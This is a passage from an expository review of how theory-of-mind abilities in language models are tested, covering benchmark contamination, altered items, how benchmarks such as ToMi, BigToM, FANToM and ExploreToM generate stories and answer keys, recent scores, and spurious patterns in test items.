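Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might give the standard answer to a false-belief test even if its training data contained no such tests. People seldom write down the obvious, so a story that mentions a misleading label usually has a character who is misled by it. Developers also train newer models to be cooperative, which may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant.

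The same researchers compared Kosinski's moved-object stories with ToMi stories rewritten in the same sentence-completion format. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on ToMi's, even though the researchers left out second-order questions. ToMi had been online for years, so exposure to a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on it. ToMi's generator also omits or repeats events in some stories, and a model that relies on the usual plot gets those stories wrong.

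Shapira and colleagues found that the best models tended to do better on older datasets across the six kinds of task they tested. They acknowledge that models may have had more opportunity to train on the older tests, or that researchers may have been building harder ones. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an independent measure of difficulty.

Kosinski revised the tasks in June and November 2023 and added the true-belief controls, and scores fell. In the final version, which has twenty tasks of each type, the older models solved none. Davinci-003, the model Ullman had tested, and GPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

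Part of that fall comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. A model that answered each of a task's sixteen questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185). To solve 75%, it would need to answer about 98% of the questions correctly. Errors within a task are probably not independent, but the calculation shows that GPT-4's 75% is a stronger result than it looks, and that davinci-003's 20% does not mean it failed most of the questions.

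GPT-4 also did well on the controls. In the popcorn story, it gave the right answer 88.5% of the time when Sam opened the bag and looked inside, and 99.6% of the time when her cousin told her the contents. Yet in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, it mostly failed when the container was transparent, so what it had learned covered only some of the ways a person can find out what is in a bag.

### Comparing published items with new ones

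A more direct test of memorisation keeps the structure of a published item and changes its content. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues did this for four established tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), and added an irony test whose items were not publicly available. They gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in fifteen separate sessions, and to about fifty people.

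| Test | What the respondent has to do | Published items | New items | GPT-4 compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where a character will look for a moved object | 4 | 3 | Both near perfect |
| Faux pas | Say whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | 10 | 5 | Worse |
| Hinting | Explain what an indirect remark is asking for | 10 | 6 | Better |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says something that is not literally true | 8 | 4 | Better |
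| Irony | Say whether a speaker meant a remark | 12 | None | Better |

GPT-4 showed no significant drop on the new items in any of the four tests. LLaMA2 did better on the new hints than on the published ones, but so did people, which suggests that the new hints were easier. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, although people found them slightly easier than the published ones. It also did very badly on the published stories, so Strachan and colleagues doubt that familiarity explains the difference.

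Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that these results overestimate GPT-4's ability because the published tests were probably in its training data. They probably were, but that alone cannot explain why GPT-4 scored equally well on stories the researchers had just written.

However, Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is convincing for hints and strange stories, where respondents have to compose an explanation, but not for false beliefs and faux pas, where a regular structure allows shortcuts.

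The order of the items is another problem. Each session began with the published items and ended with the new ones in the same chat, so the model had its own earlier answers as examples when it reached the new items. On the irony test, GPT-3.5 made more errors on early items than on later ones. Practice within the session could therefore have hidden a drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity.

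The samples were also small. For GPT-4, the Bayes factors were 0.77 for faux pas and 0.91 for hints. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the scores differ and that they don't. A value close to 1 favours neither. The results don't show a familiarity effect, but they don't rule out a modest one.

Scores on the faux pas test can mislead even without contamination. In one story, Lisa calls the curtains in her friend's new house horrible, and the question is whether she knew the curtains were new. The right answer in every story is that the speaker did not know, so a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. LLaMA2 scored 100% in all but one session and beat the human participants. GPT-4 did worse than the participants, mostly because it replied that the story didn't give enough information.

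Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark implied ignorance, implied knowledge, or was neutral. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2 did not distinguish between the neutral version and the one implying knowledge. It seems to have scored almost perfectly on the original test largely because it tended to say that people don't know things, which happened to match the answer key. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 which explanation was more likely, it got every original story right. The original test had therefore overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT-4's.

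### Do altered items test something else?

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble a person. Strachan and colleagues checked, by giving them to 757 people, each of whom answered one item. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. (The study had 1,907 participants in total, of whom 250 took the main tests and 900 judged the three-version stories.)

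Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, take this as a reason for caution about altered items. A model that fails on the transparent bag may be unable to update its idea of what Sam believes, but it may also fail because it doesn't connect transparency with being able to see the contents, or because the longer and odder story is harder to follow. Hu and colleagues use the term auxiliary demands for things a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as following a longer story. As models improve, researchers have to write trickier items to make them fail, and these tend to have more auxiliary demands.

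Developmental psychologists who simplified false-belief tasks found signs of theory of mind in children too young to pass the standard version. It would be odd to accept that children who fail a test may still have theory of mind but not to accept the same of models.

Hu and colleagues also note that putting a scene into words can affect how it is interpreted. A child watching puppets can see that Sam isn't tasting the popcorn without attaching any importance to it. If a written story states that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may reasonably infer that this matters and that Sam can rely only on the label. One of Shapira and colleagues' altered stories describes a label as "confusingly" wrong, which may likewise steer the reader.

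Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list a task's auxiliary demands, add controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. But these demands don't fully explain the models' failures, since people did better than the models on Ullman's alterations, though still far from perfectly. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone choosing a model for a sensitive job may not care why it fails.

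In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested the argument by removing one demand at a time. They took 14 of the transparent-container stories, added a phrase that spelled out a single inference, and ran each version twenty times per model. The model had to choose between the label and the real contents, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
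|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

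Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, which is evidence against the models having failed because they didn't know this. Mentioning that the character looks at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 improved dramatically only when the story stated that she recognised the contents. A nearly identical sentence about recognising the label had little effect, so the improvement could not have been due merely to an extra sentence or a longer gap after the label.

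Pi and colleagues conclude that models go beyond matching patterns but miss common-sense inferences, such as that someone who sees an object will recognise it. Keller and Eisenmann read the result more generously, as a limitation in how models represent the world rather than in how they represent beliefs. The two are hard to separate here, because inferring what a person knows from what they see is one of the basic steps in theory of mind, and the sentence that helped GPT-4 most supplied that step. The experiment shows where the models fail, but it doesn't show that the failure lies outside theory of mind.

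### New stories from a storyboard

A model can still recognise parts of a famous story after it has been altered. Getachew and Saparov (2025) avoid this in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* by generating stories that resemble the classics as little as possible. Their program, StorySim, starts from a storyboard with five parts: a set of characters, an action such as entering a room, a map of which places connect, a few fixed events, and the total number of events. The program fills in the rest at random, while staying consistent with the map, and uses a template to turn each event into a sentence.

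A typical story has eight characters, six rooms and 100 events. At the tenth event, Bob and Alice are in the same room. Alice then goes to a second room while Bob watches. After a set number of unrelated movements, she goes to a third room without Bob seeing. The question is "Where does Bob think Alice is?", and the answer is the second room. Twelve students who each answered 50 such questions averaged 96%.

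Getachew and Saparov generated random five-event stories, the same length as the Sally-Anne task, to allow a direct comparison. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne version, but on the random stories GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

If the random stories were as hard as the familiar ones, familiarity would account for 25 points of GPT-4's score and 13 of R1's. But the two sets may differ in difficulty despite being the same length, since the random stories ask about a person moving between numbered rooms instead of a hidden toy. The student results can't rule this out because they come from the longer stories. On those, GPT-4's most common error was replying that it lacked enough information, much as it did on the faux pas test. If it lost points the same way on the short stories, familiarity accounts for less than 25 points of its score.

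Getachew and Saparov also searched for runs of five words from their longer stories in C4, a large collection of web text that developers often use for training, and found no matches. This is reasonable evidence that the stories are new, but it gives little indication of whether the models had trained on similar puzzles about people moving between rooms.

The latest version of the study includes newer models that the researchers ran in the first half of 2026, among them GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family. These models answered second-order questions about 100-event stories, such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" As a control, they also had to say where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her, a question that has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. Another control replaced the people with objects.

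Every model did far worse on the belief question than on the controls, so the models' trouble was not only with following a long list of movements. Some of the gap may come from extra search, because on the belief question the model has to work out which scene to look for, which the control question specifies. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only nine points on the belief question, despite the two years between them.

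These results show that success on short stories is a poor guide to performance on long ones. They don't show that familiar tests inflate the newer models' scores, because Getachew and Saparov ran the Sally-Anne comparison only on GPT-4 and R1. The models' ranking also changed with the type of question. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on the first-order questions and worst on the second-order ones, where it often just named the first room in which the characters had met.

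### The same problem in a different setting

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) kept the logic of a problem fixed and changed its subject. In the first setting, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about what is inside and likes one or both fruits, and the model has to predict which container the character will open. The character will usually open the box, because the basket is worth the walk only if they believe the box holds only a fruit they dislike.

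In the second setting, the character is at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and genres replace fruit. Every situation in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents in each setting. In both settings, its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that combined beliefs, desires and costs, although the agreement was weaker for films. GPT-4o would have looked fairly competent if it had been judged on either setting alone.

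However, GPT-4o's predictions for matching situations in the two settings were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.48. The researchers also asked it to infer the character's beliefs and desires from what the character did. Its inferences about beliefs were consistent across the settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but those about desires were not, at 0.18. They conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of how mental states cause behaviour.

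That conclusion is probably too strong for the evidence. About 85% of the correct predictions in each setting are the same answer (the nearer container or the earlier film), and correlations tend to be low when most answers are alike. The experiment also had no human participants for comparison. A person might well treat an 85-minute wait differently from a fifty-step walk, since a festival visitor may be happy to wait for a better film. The strong result for beliefs also suggests that some of what GPT-4o had learned transferred. The experiment dates from November 2024 and used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what later models would do.

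### Memorised items or a learned pattern

None of these experiments clearly shows a model reciting memorised test items. The comparison by Strachan and colleagues was the best suited to detect this, and GPT-4 did about as well on new stories as on published ones. The perfect Sally-Anne scores in StorySim could come from memorised items, but a model that had learned only the plot would also get them. Getting models to reproduce the test text, as with ToMi, gives better evidence of memorisation.

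The evidence that models learned a narrow pattern is much stronger, at least for models of GPT-4's generation. GPT-4 got 97.5% on standard moved-object stories and 0% when the containers were transparent, and its wrong answers were the ones that would have been correct for the standard plot. LLaMA2's tendency to attribute ignorance is a cruder example of such a pattern. GPT-4o's uneven transfer from fruit to films also suggests one, with the reservations above. If researchers estimate *a* in the formula at the start of this section from new stories that keep the old plot, they will measure the effect of memorised wording but miss the effect of the pattern, and so underestimate the inflation.

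Other failures and successes fit neither explanation. The newer models may make errors on 100-event stories because the task is hard, and some of Ullman's altered items are hard enough that people get them wrong too. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 matched adults overall on a newly handwritten test and beat them on sixth-order questions. Memorised items cannot explain that result, and a rule learned from simple Sally-Anne stories would not help a model much with six nested mental states.

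A model can also learn a pattern that applies beyond false-belief stories. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, while it solved false-belief tasks. They found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between words) that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same signature appeared when the representation was an outdated photograph rather than a belief, and even in tasks that did not use natural language. Unlike a memorised story, this general mechanism would let a model pass a new Sally-Anne story for legitimate reasons, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

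## How machine-generated scenarios are made

Researchers who want theory of mind stories that no model has been trained on usually generate them by machine. The program also tracks who is in the room when an object is moved, so it can work out the answer to every question by itself. Real conversations come with no such record, and Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues argue in *ToMATO* that recording people and asking what they were thinking is expensive, raises privacy problems and may produce inaccurate answers.

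A machine can also change one fact in a story and leave the rest unchanged, which is tedious to do well by hand. It can write many stories too. DynToM, one of the larger benchmarks, has 78,100 questions, while Kosinski's study had forty tasks.

Situations in which characters hold different beliefs are also uncommon, so anyone who wants them for a test has to create them deliberately. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a program write 1,000 random stories about people entering rooms, leaving them and moving objects. In at least 78% of the stories, none of the belief questions had an answer that depended on which character it was about. Sclar and colleagues suspect that such situations are also uncommon in ordinary text, such as news articles.

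### Sentence templates

The oldest method is a small grammar. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, listed people, objects, containers and rooms, along with the actions that each could take part in. Their dataset usually goes by the name ToM-bAbi, after bAbi, an earlier set of toy reasoning problems from Facebook. A false-belief story in this style looks like this:

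> Lena entered the garage. Omar entered the garage. The rope is in the crate. Lena exited the garage. Omar moved the rope to the locker.

For a true-belief story, the program leaves out Lena's exit. For a second-order story, it adds that Omar exited the garage and Lena entered it again. Lena then knows where the rope is, but Omar doesn't know that she knows. The type of story fixes the answer to all four questions, so nobody has to label anything:

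| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the rope at the beginning? | Crate | Crate | Crate |
| Where is the rope really? | Locker | Locker | Locker |
| Where will Lena look for the rope? | Locker | Crate | Locker |
| Where does Omar think that Lena searches for the rope? | Locker | Crate | Crate |

These answers are correct only if the assumptions behind them hold. In the last column, Lena walks into the garage, and no sentence mentions her opening the locker. The key is still based on her knowing what is inside, because Nematzadeh and colleagues treat every container as transparent, so that anyone who enters a room learns where everything is. They wanted to avoid a sentence such as "Lena looks inside the locker", which would have given away the type of story. The models of 2018 trained on thousands of these stories and could learn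 the convention. A model tested zero-shot has had no such training, so "crate" is a reasonable answer, because an ordinary locker hides its contents.

ToMi, introduced by Le, Boureau and Nickel in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, makes the sequence of sentences less predictable. Its program inserts irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that Omar dislikes the celery. The program also tracks each character's beliefs as it generates a story, uses them to classify the story, and discards surplus stories to leave equal numbers of the three types.

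The sentences in ToMi are still stiff, and some of the scenes are odd. Because the program picks objects and containers independently, it can put an apple in a bottle. Its characters can only enter a room, leave it or move something.

The Hi-ToM benchmark (*HI-TOM*, 2023) keeps the Sally-Anne plot but asks about beliefs nested up to four deep. It has 1,200 questions with fifteen answer options each, so guessing scores about 7%. In a story of this kind, Ana, Ben and Carl are in a garage with a rope in a crate. Ana leaves. Ben moves the rope to a locker and leaves, and Carl then moves it to a bucket. Where does Carl think Ben thinks Ana thinks the rope is? The answer is the crate, because Ana last saw it there and both of the others know this. When people leave one at a time like this, the program that generates the story can answer a question of any depth by finding which of the people named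 in the question left first and where the rope was at that moment.

The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) lists deception and the separation of public from private information among Hi-ToM's additions. Both complicate that simple rule. If Carl tells Ana afterwards that the rope is in the sink, the answer depends on whether Ana trusts him, and the builder needs another convention to decide whether she does. Sclar and colleagues also point out that Hi-ToM allows such messages only at the end of a story.

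### Causal templates filled by a language model

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM, presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, from a fixed causal diagram instead of fixed sentences. In the diagram, what people perceive shapes their beliefs, and their beliefs and desires shape their actions. GPT-4 then wrote one sentence for each part of the diagram.

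Here is a story on that plan. Ines, a florist, wants to send a customer red tulips, and packs a box with them. While she is on the phone, a colleague swaps them for yellow ones. GPT-4 would also write a sentence in which Ines sees the swap, another in which she doesn't, and an action to go with each: she repacks the box, or she hands it to the courier. A program then puts the sentences together in different ways:

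| Condition | What the story reveals | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Whether Ines saw the swap | What she believes is in the box |
| Forward action | Whether Ines saw the swap | What she will do |
| Backward belief | What Ines does next | What she believes is in the box |

Each condition has a true-belief and a false-belief version. Other versions state or omit Ines's original belief, or replace the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a delivery van driving past. BigToM has 5,000 items, with 25 conditions for each of 200 sets of sentences. Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also got the true-belief version right, because a model that overlooked the swap would pass the false-belief version by accident.

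The answer key follows from the diagram as long as GPT-4's sentences convey what they are meant to. This is a fairly safe assumption for forward belief, where the story practically states what Ines knows. It is less safe for backward belief. Handing over the box is supposed to show that Ines doesn't know about the swap, but she may have noticed it and decided that yellow was acceptable. In this condition, human participants agreed with the key on 82% of the true-belief items and 72% of the false-belief items.

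Two of the researchers checked half of the 200 sets and judged that 92% and 96% of these followed the intended structure. The team estimates the rate of common-sense errors at about 3%. In a separate study, participants rated 200 BigToM items, 50 items written by experts and 50 from SocialIQa, a large benchmark written by crowdworkers. BigToM received the highest average ratings for being easy to understand, having a clear answer and being coherent. It scored clearly higher than SocialIQa and comparably to or better than the expert items. However, participants rated only forward-belief items, so their ratings don't cover the condition in which people most often disagreed with the answer key.

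GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a story with all the facts in view differs from inferring a fact that someone has removed. Their results support this. Although GPT-4 had written all the items, without examples or a stated initial belief it got both versions right for 97% of the forward-belief items, 79% of the forward-action items and only 40% of the backward-belief items. They also had Claude-2 write a second set of items. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and did better than Claude-2. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 didn't benefit from being tested on its own items, though both models were trained on a lot of similar text and may share patterns that a human writer's work wouldn't have.

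### Conversations in which people come and go

In the stories described so far, a narrator reports who saw what. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used conversations instead in *FANToM* because narrators tend to include hints, such as stating that Carlos did not see the apple move. Its 256 conversations are small talk among people who have just met. A script chooses who leaves and when, picks one of 64 reasons for leaving (such as a parking meter or a pet that needs attention), and prompts an older OpenAI model, davinci-003, to write the next part of the conversation.

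Suppose that Maya goes to fetch coffee. While she is away, Ravi mentions that he has adopted a greyhound. Maya comes back and the talk turns to dog food. GPT-4 then does most of the remaining work:

1. It lists what the others discussed while Maya was away and did not repeat when she returned.
2. It turns this into factual questions, such as what breed Ravi's dog is.
3. It answers each question twice, once from the part Maya missed ("a greyhound") and once from the part she heard ("there is no information about the breed").
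4. It rewrites the question and both answers so that they are about Maya's beliefs.

The correct answer is the one based on what Maya heard. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave the wrong answer more words in common with the conversation, to catch models that merely match words. They also test the same piece of knowledge in several other ways, such as by asking the model to list everyone who knows the breed. Under their strictest score, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers all the questions about that piece of knowledge.

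Three crowdworkers read each conversation. Ten conversations were flagged as incoherent by at least one worker, though none by a majority, and Kim and colleagues revised all ten. Crowdworkers also checked the two-option belief questions, and the team removed the question sets that workers marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total.

Some doubtful items remain. In one, Collin tells Elena about his family's New Year's Eve tradition, and she leaves. Nina then comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. But Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena, in which case he would assume that she does know. The script may have caused the confusion, because its standard instruction for a new arrival is that the person "comes back after leaving the conversation", which makes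 no sense for someone who was never there.

In another item, Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering her goals. Gina arrives later and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. GPT-4 had to produce an answer from what Gina heard, and according to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna got through the hard workouts by listening to upbeat songs. This is the better of the two options, but a careful reader might prefer to say that Gina doesn't know.

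### Characters with motives

*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives its characters preferences and intentions, which those in the Sally-Anne story lack, so that its questions can cover feelings as well as locations. Each story has a mover, who does something with an object, and an observer, who may or may not notice. A program makes the mover considerate, inconsiderate or negativistic (roughly, contrary), decides whether each character likes or dislikes the object, and sometimes gives the mover a false belief about what the observer likes. GPT-3.5 then writes a matching intention and action, and turns the resulting plot into a story.

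Suppose Priya loves a kite, but Tom thinks she hates it. Tom is considerate, so he hides it in his locker so she won't have to see it. Priya sees him do it. One question is where she thinks the kite is. Another is whether it has become more or less accessible to her. The expected answer is "less", because people don't help themselves to things in someone else's locker. A third question is how she would feel about what Tom did.

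Priya can't see Tom's kind intention, only that he has taken her favourite kite, so the answer key marks her attitude as negative. A model that answers "positive" because Tom is described as "considerate" gets it wrong. Xu and colleagues gave the mover mistaken ideas so that this shortcut would fail, and their error analysis suggests that it does. In over 95% of the stories where GPT-4 Turbo mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, the mover was inconsiderate or negativistic.

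In OpenToM, logical rules supplied some of the answers, and people labeled the questions that the rules couldn't settle. The team also checked the drafts for stories that contradicted common sense, stated an answer outright or shared too many words with a question. They rewrote 17.8% of them by hand. The final benchmark has 696 stories, including 100 extra-long ones by GPT-4 Turbo, with 23 questions per story.

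Three annotators then answered questions about 100 of the stories. Xu and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It was about 0.99 for locations, 0.86 for attitudes, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for questions about accessibility and how full a container was. Agreement on attitudes is high partly because Xu and colleagues made the contrast between what the observer likes and what the mover does as strong as they could. They acknowledge that real emotions are more complicated and can build up over many events. The annotators were all computer science students, who might share assumptions about lockers and kites that other people don't.

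### Writing the thoughts before the words

Shinoda and colleagues use models to generate the mental states as well as the dialogue. Two copies of Llama-3-70B play two characters, each with its own goal and personality. Before each line, the speaking copy must write a thought in brackets that starts with a set phrase such as "I feel" or "I think that he/she wants". The program deletes the thought before passing the line to the other copy.

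For example, Dana's flatmate Luis asks to hold a party on Saturday. The copy playing Dana writes that she feels cornered, but has her say that Saturday could work. The copy playing Luis receives only her spoken words and writes that Dana probably feels relieved. The test question is what Luis thinks Dana feels, and the correct answer is "relieved". Dana actually feels cornered, so Luis has a false belief about an emotion, a case few earlier benchmarks had covered.

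Human judges found misunderstandings of this kind in 51% of the cases they examined when the program hid both the thoughts and the character descriptions, and in 30.5% when it hid neither. The finished benchmark has 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions, 806 of them about false beliefs.

The method's weakness is that a reader may not be able to recover the thought from the conversation. Dana has no real feelings to check an answer against, and "Saturday could work" is compatible with several moods. The wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other moments. This keeps the style of all four options alike, but a mood can last, so a wrong option may also be true. Shinoda and colleagues kept only questions that both a majority of crowdworkers and GPT-4o mini considered valid. People then scored 87.3% overall, but only about 72% on false beliefs about emotions, with 32 questions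 per category.

Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the nine models in the original study, with 77.9% against 73.5% for GPT-4o mini. Shinoda and colleagues say the comparison is unfair to other models because a Llama model wrote the material, but they do not measure the advantage. The selection of questions may also have favoured items GPT-4o mini could answer, because that model helped decide which to keep.

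DynToM also fixes the mental states before the dialogue, but does so across five linked scenes. In *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo plan how a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions develop, with a reason for each change, and then write conversations to fit. A hairdresser might be concerned about a friend's job in the first scene and seriously worried by the second. Some questions cover a single scene, and others cover how or why a state changed. The right answers and most of the wrong ones come from the plan.

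Four annotators rated the plans and scenes for qualities such as coherence and authenticity. Xiao and colleagues discarded any that averaged below 4 out of 5, which left 85.4% of the plans and 88.7% of the scenes. The human scores still give reason to doubt the answer key. People scored 77.7% overall, ahead of GPT-4o's 64.0%, but on questions about what a character does in a single scene, they scored 76.7% and GPT-4o scored 95.1%.

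GPT-4o probably didn't benefit much from sharing a developer with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the plans. GPT-4 Turbo itself scored 80.5% on those questions, and Llama-3.1-70B, from another company, scored 91.8%. Fatigue could be part of the explanation, since ten students answered 23,430 questions between them, or about 2,300 each if they shared the work evenly.

### Searching for stories that defeat a model

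These benchmarks stay as difficult as they were at release, while models improve. ExploreToM, by Sclar and colleagues, instead searches for new stories that a chosen model gets wrong.

It begins by asking a language model for a complete setting, with people, rooms, objects and containers that belong together. A program then takes over, using a list of actions for which the researchers hand-coded when each can happen and what everyone present will believe afterwards. Characters can move things, talk in private, make announcements, or alter an object, for instance by salting an apple. Someone may watch in secret or miss an event while looking at a phone, so one character can be wrong about what another saw. StorySim's storyboards also let a program track the events, but they do not change in response to the model's answers.

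ExploreToM adds a few actions at a time and quizzes the target model on each unfinished story *s*. A search method called A* decides which story to extend next by looking for the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where *g* is the share of questions the target model gets right. The user can also ask for a certain number of people or important events, and *h* estimates how likely the story is to end up meeting those conditions. To compute it, the program samples 50 random continuations, takes the share that fails the conditions, and multiplies it by 0.1. Suppose the model answers 50% of the questions about one story correctly, and 20% of its continuations fail, which gives 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. For another story, the figures are 40% and 80%, which gives 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48. The program extends the second story, because the model's poor answers outweigh the lower chance of meeting the conditions.

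No language model writes the questions or the answers. When a human checker answered 100 questions about the bare stories, 99 of the answers matched the key. A language model can rewrite the stories in more natural prose, but only 89 answers matched on another 100 questions about rewritten stories. Rewriting can make a story ambiguous, and it sometimes spells out what a character knows. Sclar and colleagues therefore test models on the bare stories and use the rewritten ones only for training.

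GPT-4o answered only 9% of the first-order questions correctly on the hardest kinds of story the search found in 2024, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. These are the worst results of a search for stories that models fail on, so they shouldn't be read as the models' general level. GPT-4o scored 61% on a broader sample of stories aimed at it, and 68% and 74% on stories aimed at the other two models. A model is therefore at a disadvantage on stories designed to defeat it, but those stories are hard for other models too.

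GPT-4o scored 58% on questions whose answer depended on which character they were about, but 37% on questions to which every character would have given the same answer. The failures therefore did not come mainly from confusing one mind with another. The second kind of question requires only keeping track of events, and Sclar and colleagues conclude that models lacked this skill, which theory of mind depends on.

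They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions and answers from ExploreToM, and then tested it on five older benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The model gained 27 points on ToMi, but the benchmarks that improved most were those whose stories consist of the same actions as the training data. The gains were much smaller on BigToM and OpenToM, where a language model wrote the prose. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of change on FANToM to length, since its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training stories had at most 300. FANToM's metric is also so strict that the model scored almost zero before training on these stories, and a modest improvement might not have shown up.

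### Results from 2026

Model scores on FANToM have risen considerably. In 2023, the best score on complete question sets by a model not trained on the benchmark was 26.6%, from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. In 2026, on a sample of 174 question sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The two years' scores aren't strictly comparable, because a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the 2026 answers, while Kim and colleagues graded the 2023 answers by matching words and measuring similarity.

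The newer models did much better when choosing between two statements about a character's belief than when listing everyone who knew something. They sometimes assumed that a latecomer knew what the group had discussed earlier. They also left out people who had been present but had not explicitly confirmed what they knew.

The human score on FANToM is 87.5%, because student volunteers got 28 of 32 question sets entirely right. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 95%. The models probably still score lower than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and it is unreasonable to expect a perfect score on a benchmark that includes items like the one about Nina and Elena.

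For the other benchmarks, the most recent results come from small open models, which are much weaker than the systems above. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three of them on Hi-ToM, OpenToM and DynToM. The second figure in each cell is the score when the prompt also included up to four solved questions from the same group of stories or linked scenes:

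| Benchmark | Answer options | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 15 | 41.4% / 60.3% | 40.7% / 60.6% | 32.6% / 39.5% |
| OpenToM | 3–6 | 42.5% / 56.4% | 40.5% / 60.4% | 35.6% / 28.9% |
| DynToM | 7–8 | 19.7% / 32.6% | 35.7% / 39.9% | 13.0% / 13.3% |

GPT-oss-20B did no better than chance on DynToM. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.4% on Hi-ToM here but 30% in the tests by Sclar and colleagues, so how researchers run a benchmark can change a score as much as a fair amount of training does.

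The solved questions raised the Hi-ToM scores of two of the models by about twenty points. Saxena and colleagues take gains like this as a sign that standard testing understates what models can achieve. They may be right, but Hi-ToM generates all the answers to a story from a single record of who saw what, so a few answers can reveal a good deal about the rest.

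## Patterns in the data that give the answer away

Every story in a benchmark can be new to a model and still be solvable without any thought about what the characters believe. This happens when the items share a spurious pattern, a regularity that gives away the answer without the reasoning being tested. The five items below have different plots and avoid the famous names:

| Story | Question | Options |
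|---|---|---|
| Hana hangs her scarf on the hook and goes upstairs. Piet puts it in the drawer. | Where will Hana look for it? | Drawer / hook |
| A tin marked "tea" is full of buttons. Joel has never opened it. | What does Joel expect to find? | Tea / buttons |
| Amina reads that the talk is in Room 4. The organisers move it to Room 9 without telling her. | Where will Amina go? | Room 4 / Room 9 |
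| Ken hears that the train leaves at six. The railway changes the time to seven, but the news doesn't reach him. | When does Ken think the train leaves? | Seven / six |
| Lev sees his sister wrap a book. She swaps it for a puzzle while he is asleep. | What does Lev think is in the parcel? | Puzzle / book |

The rule "choose the option that the story mentions first" scores 100% because every character has a false belief and every story mentions the outdated fact before the new one. Someone checking the items one by one would miss this flaw, since each is a sensible question with a clear answer. If Lev had watched his sister make the swap, the answer would be "puzzle" and the rule would fail. Adding an equal number of such true-belief stories would lower the rule's score to 50%.

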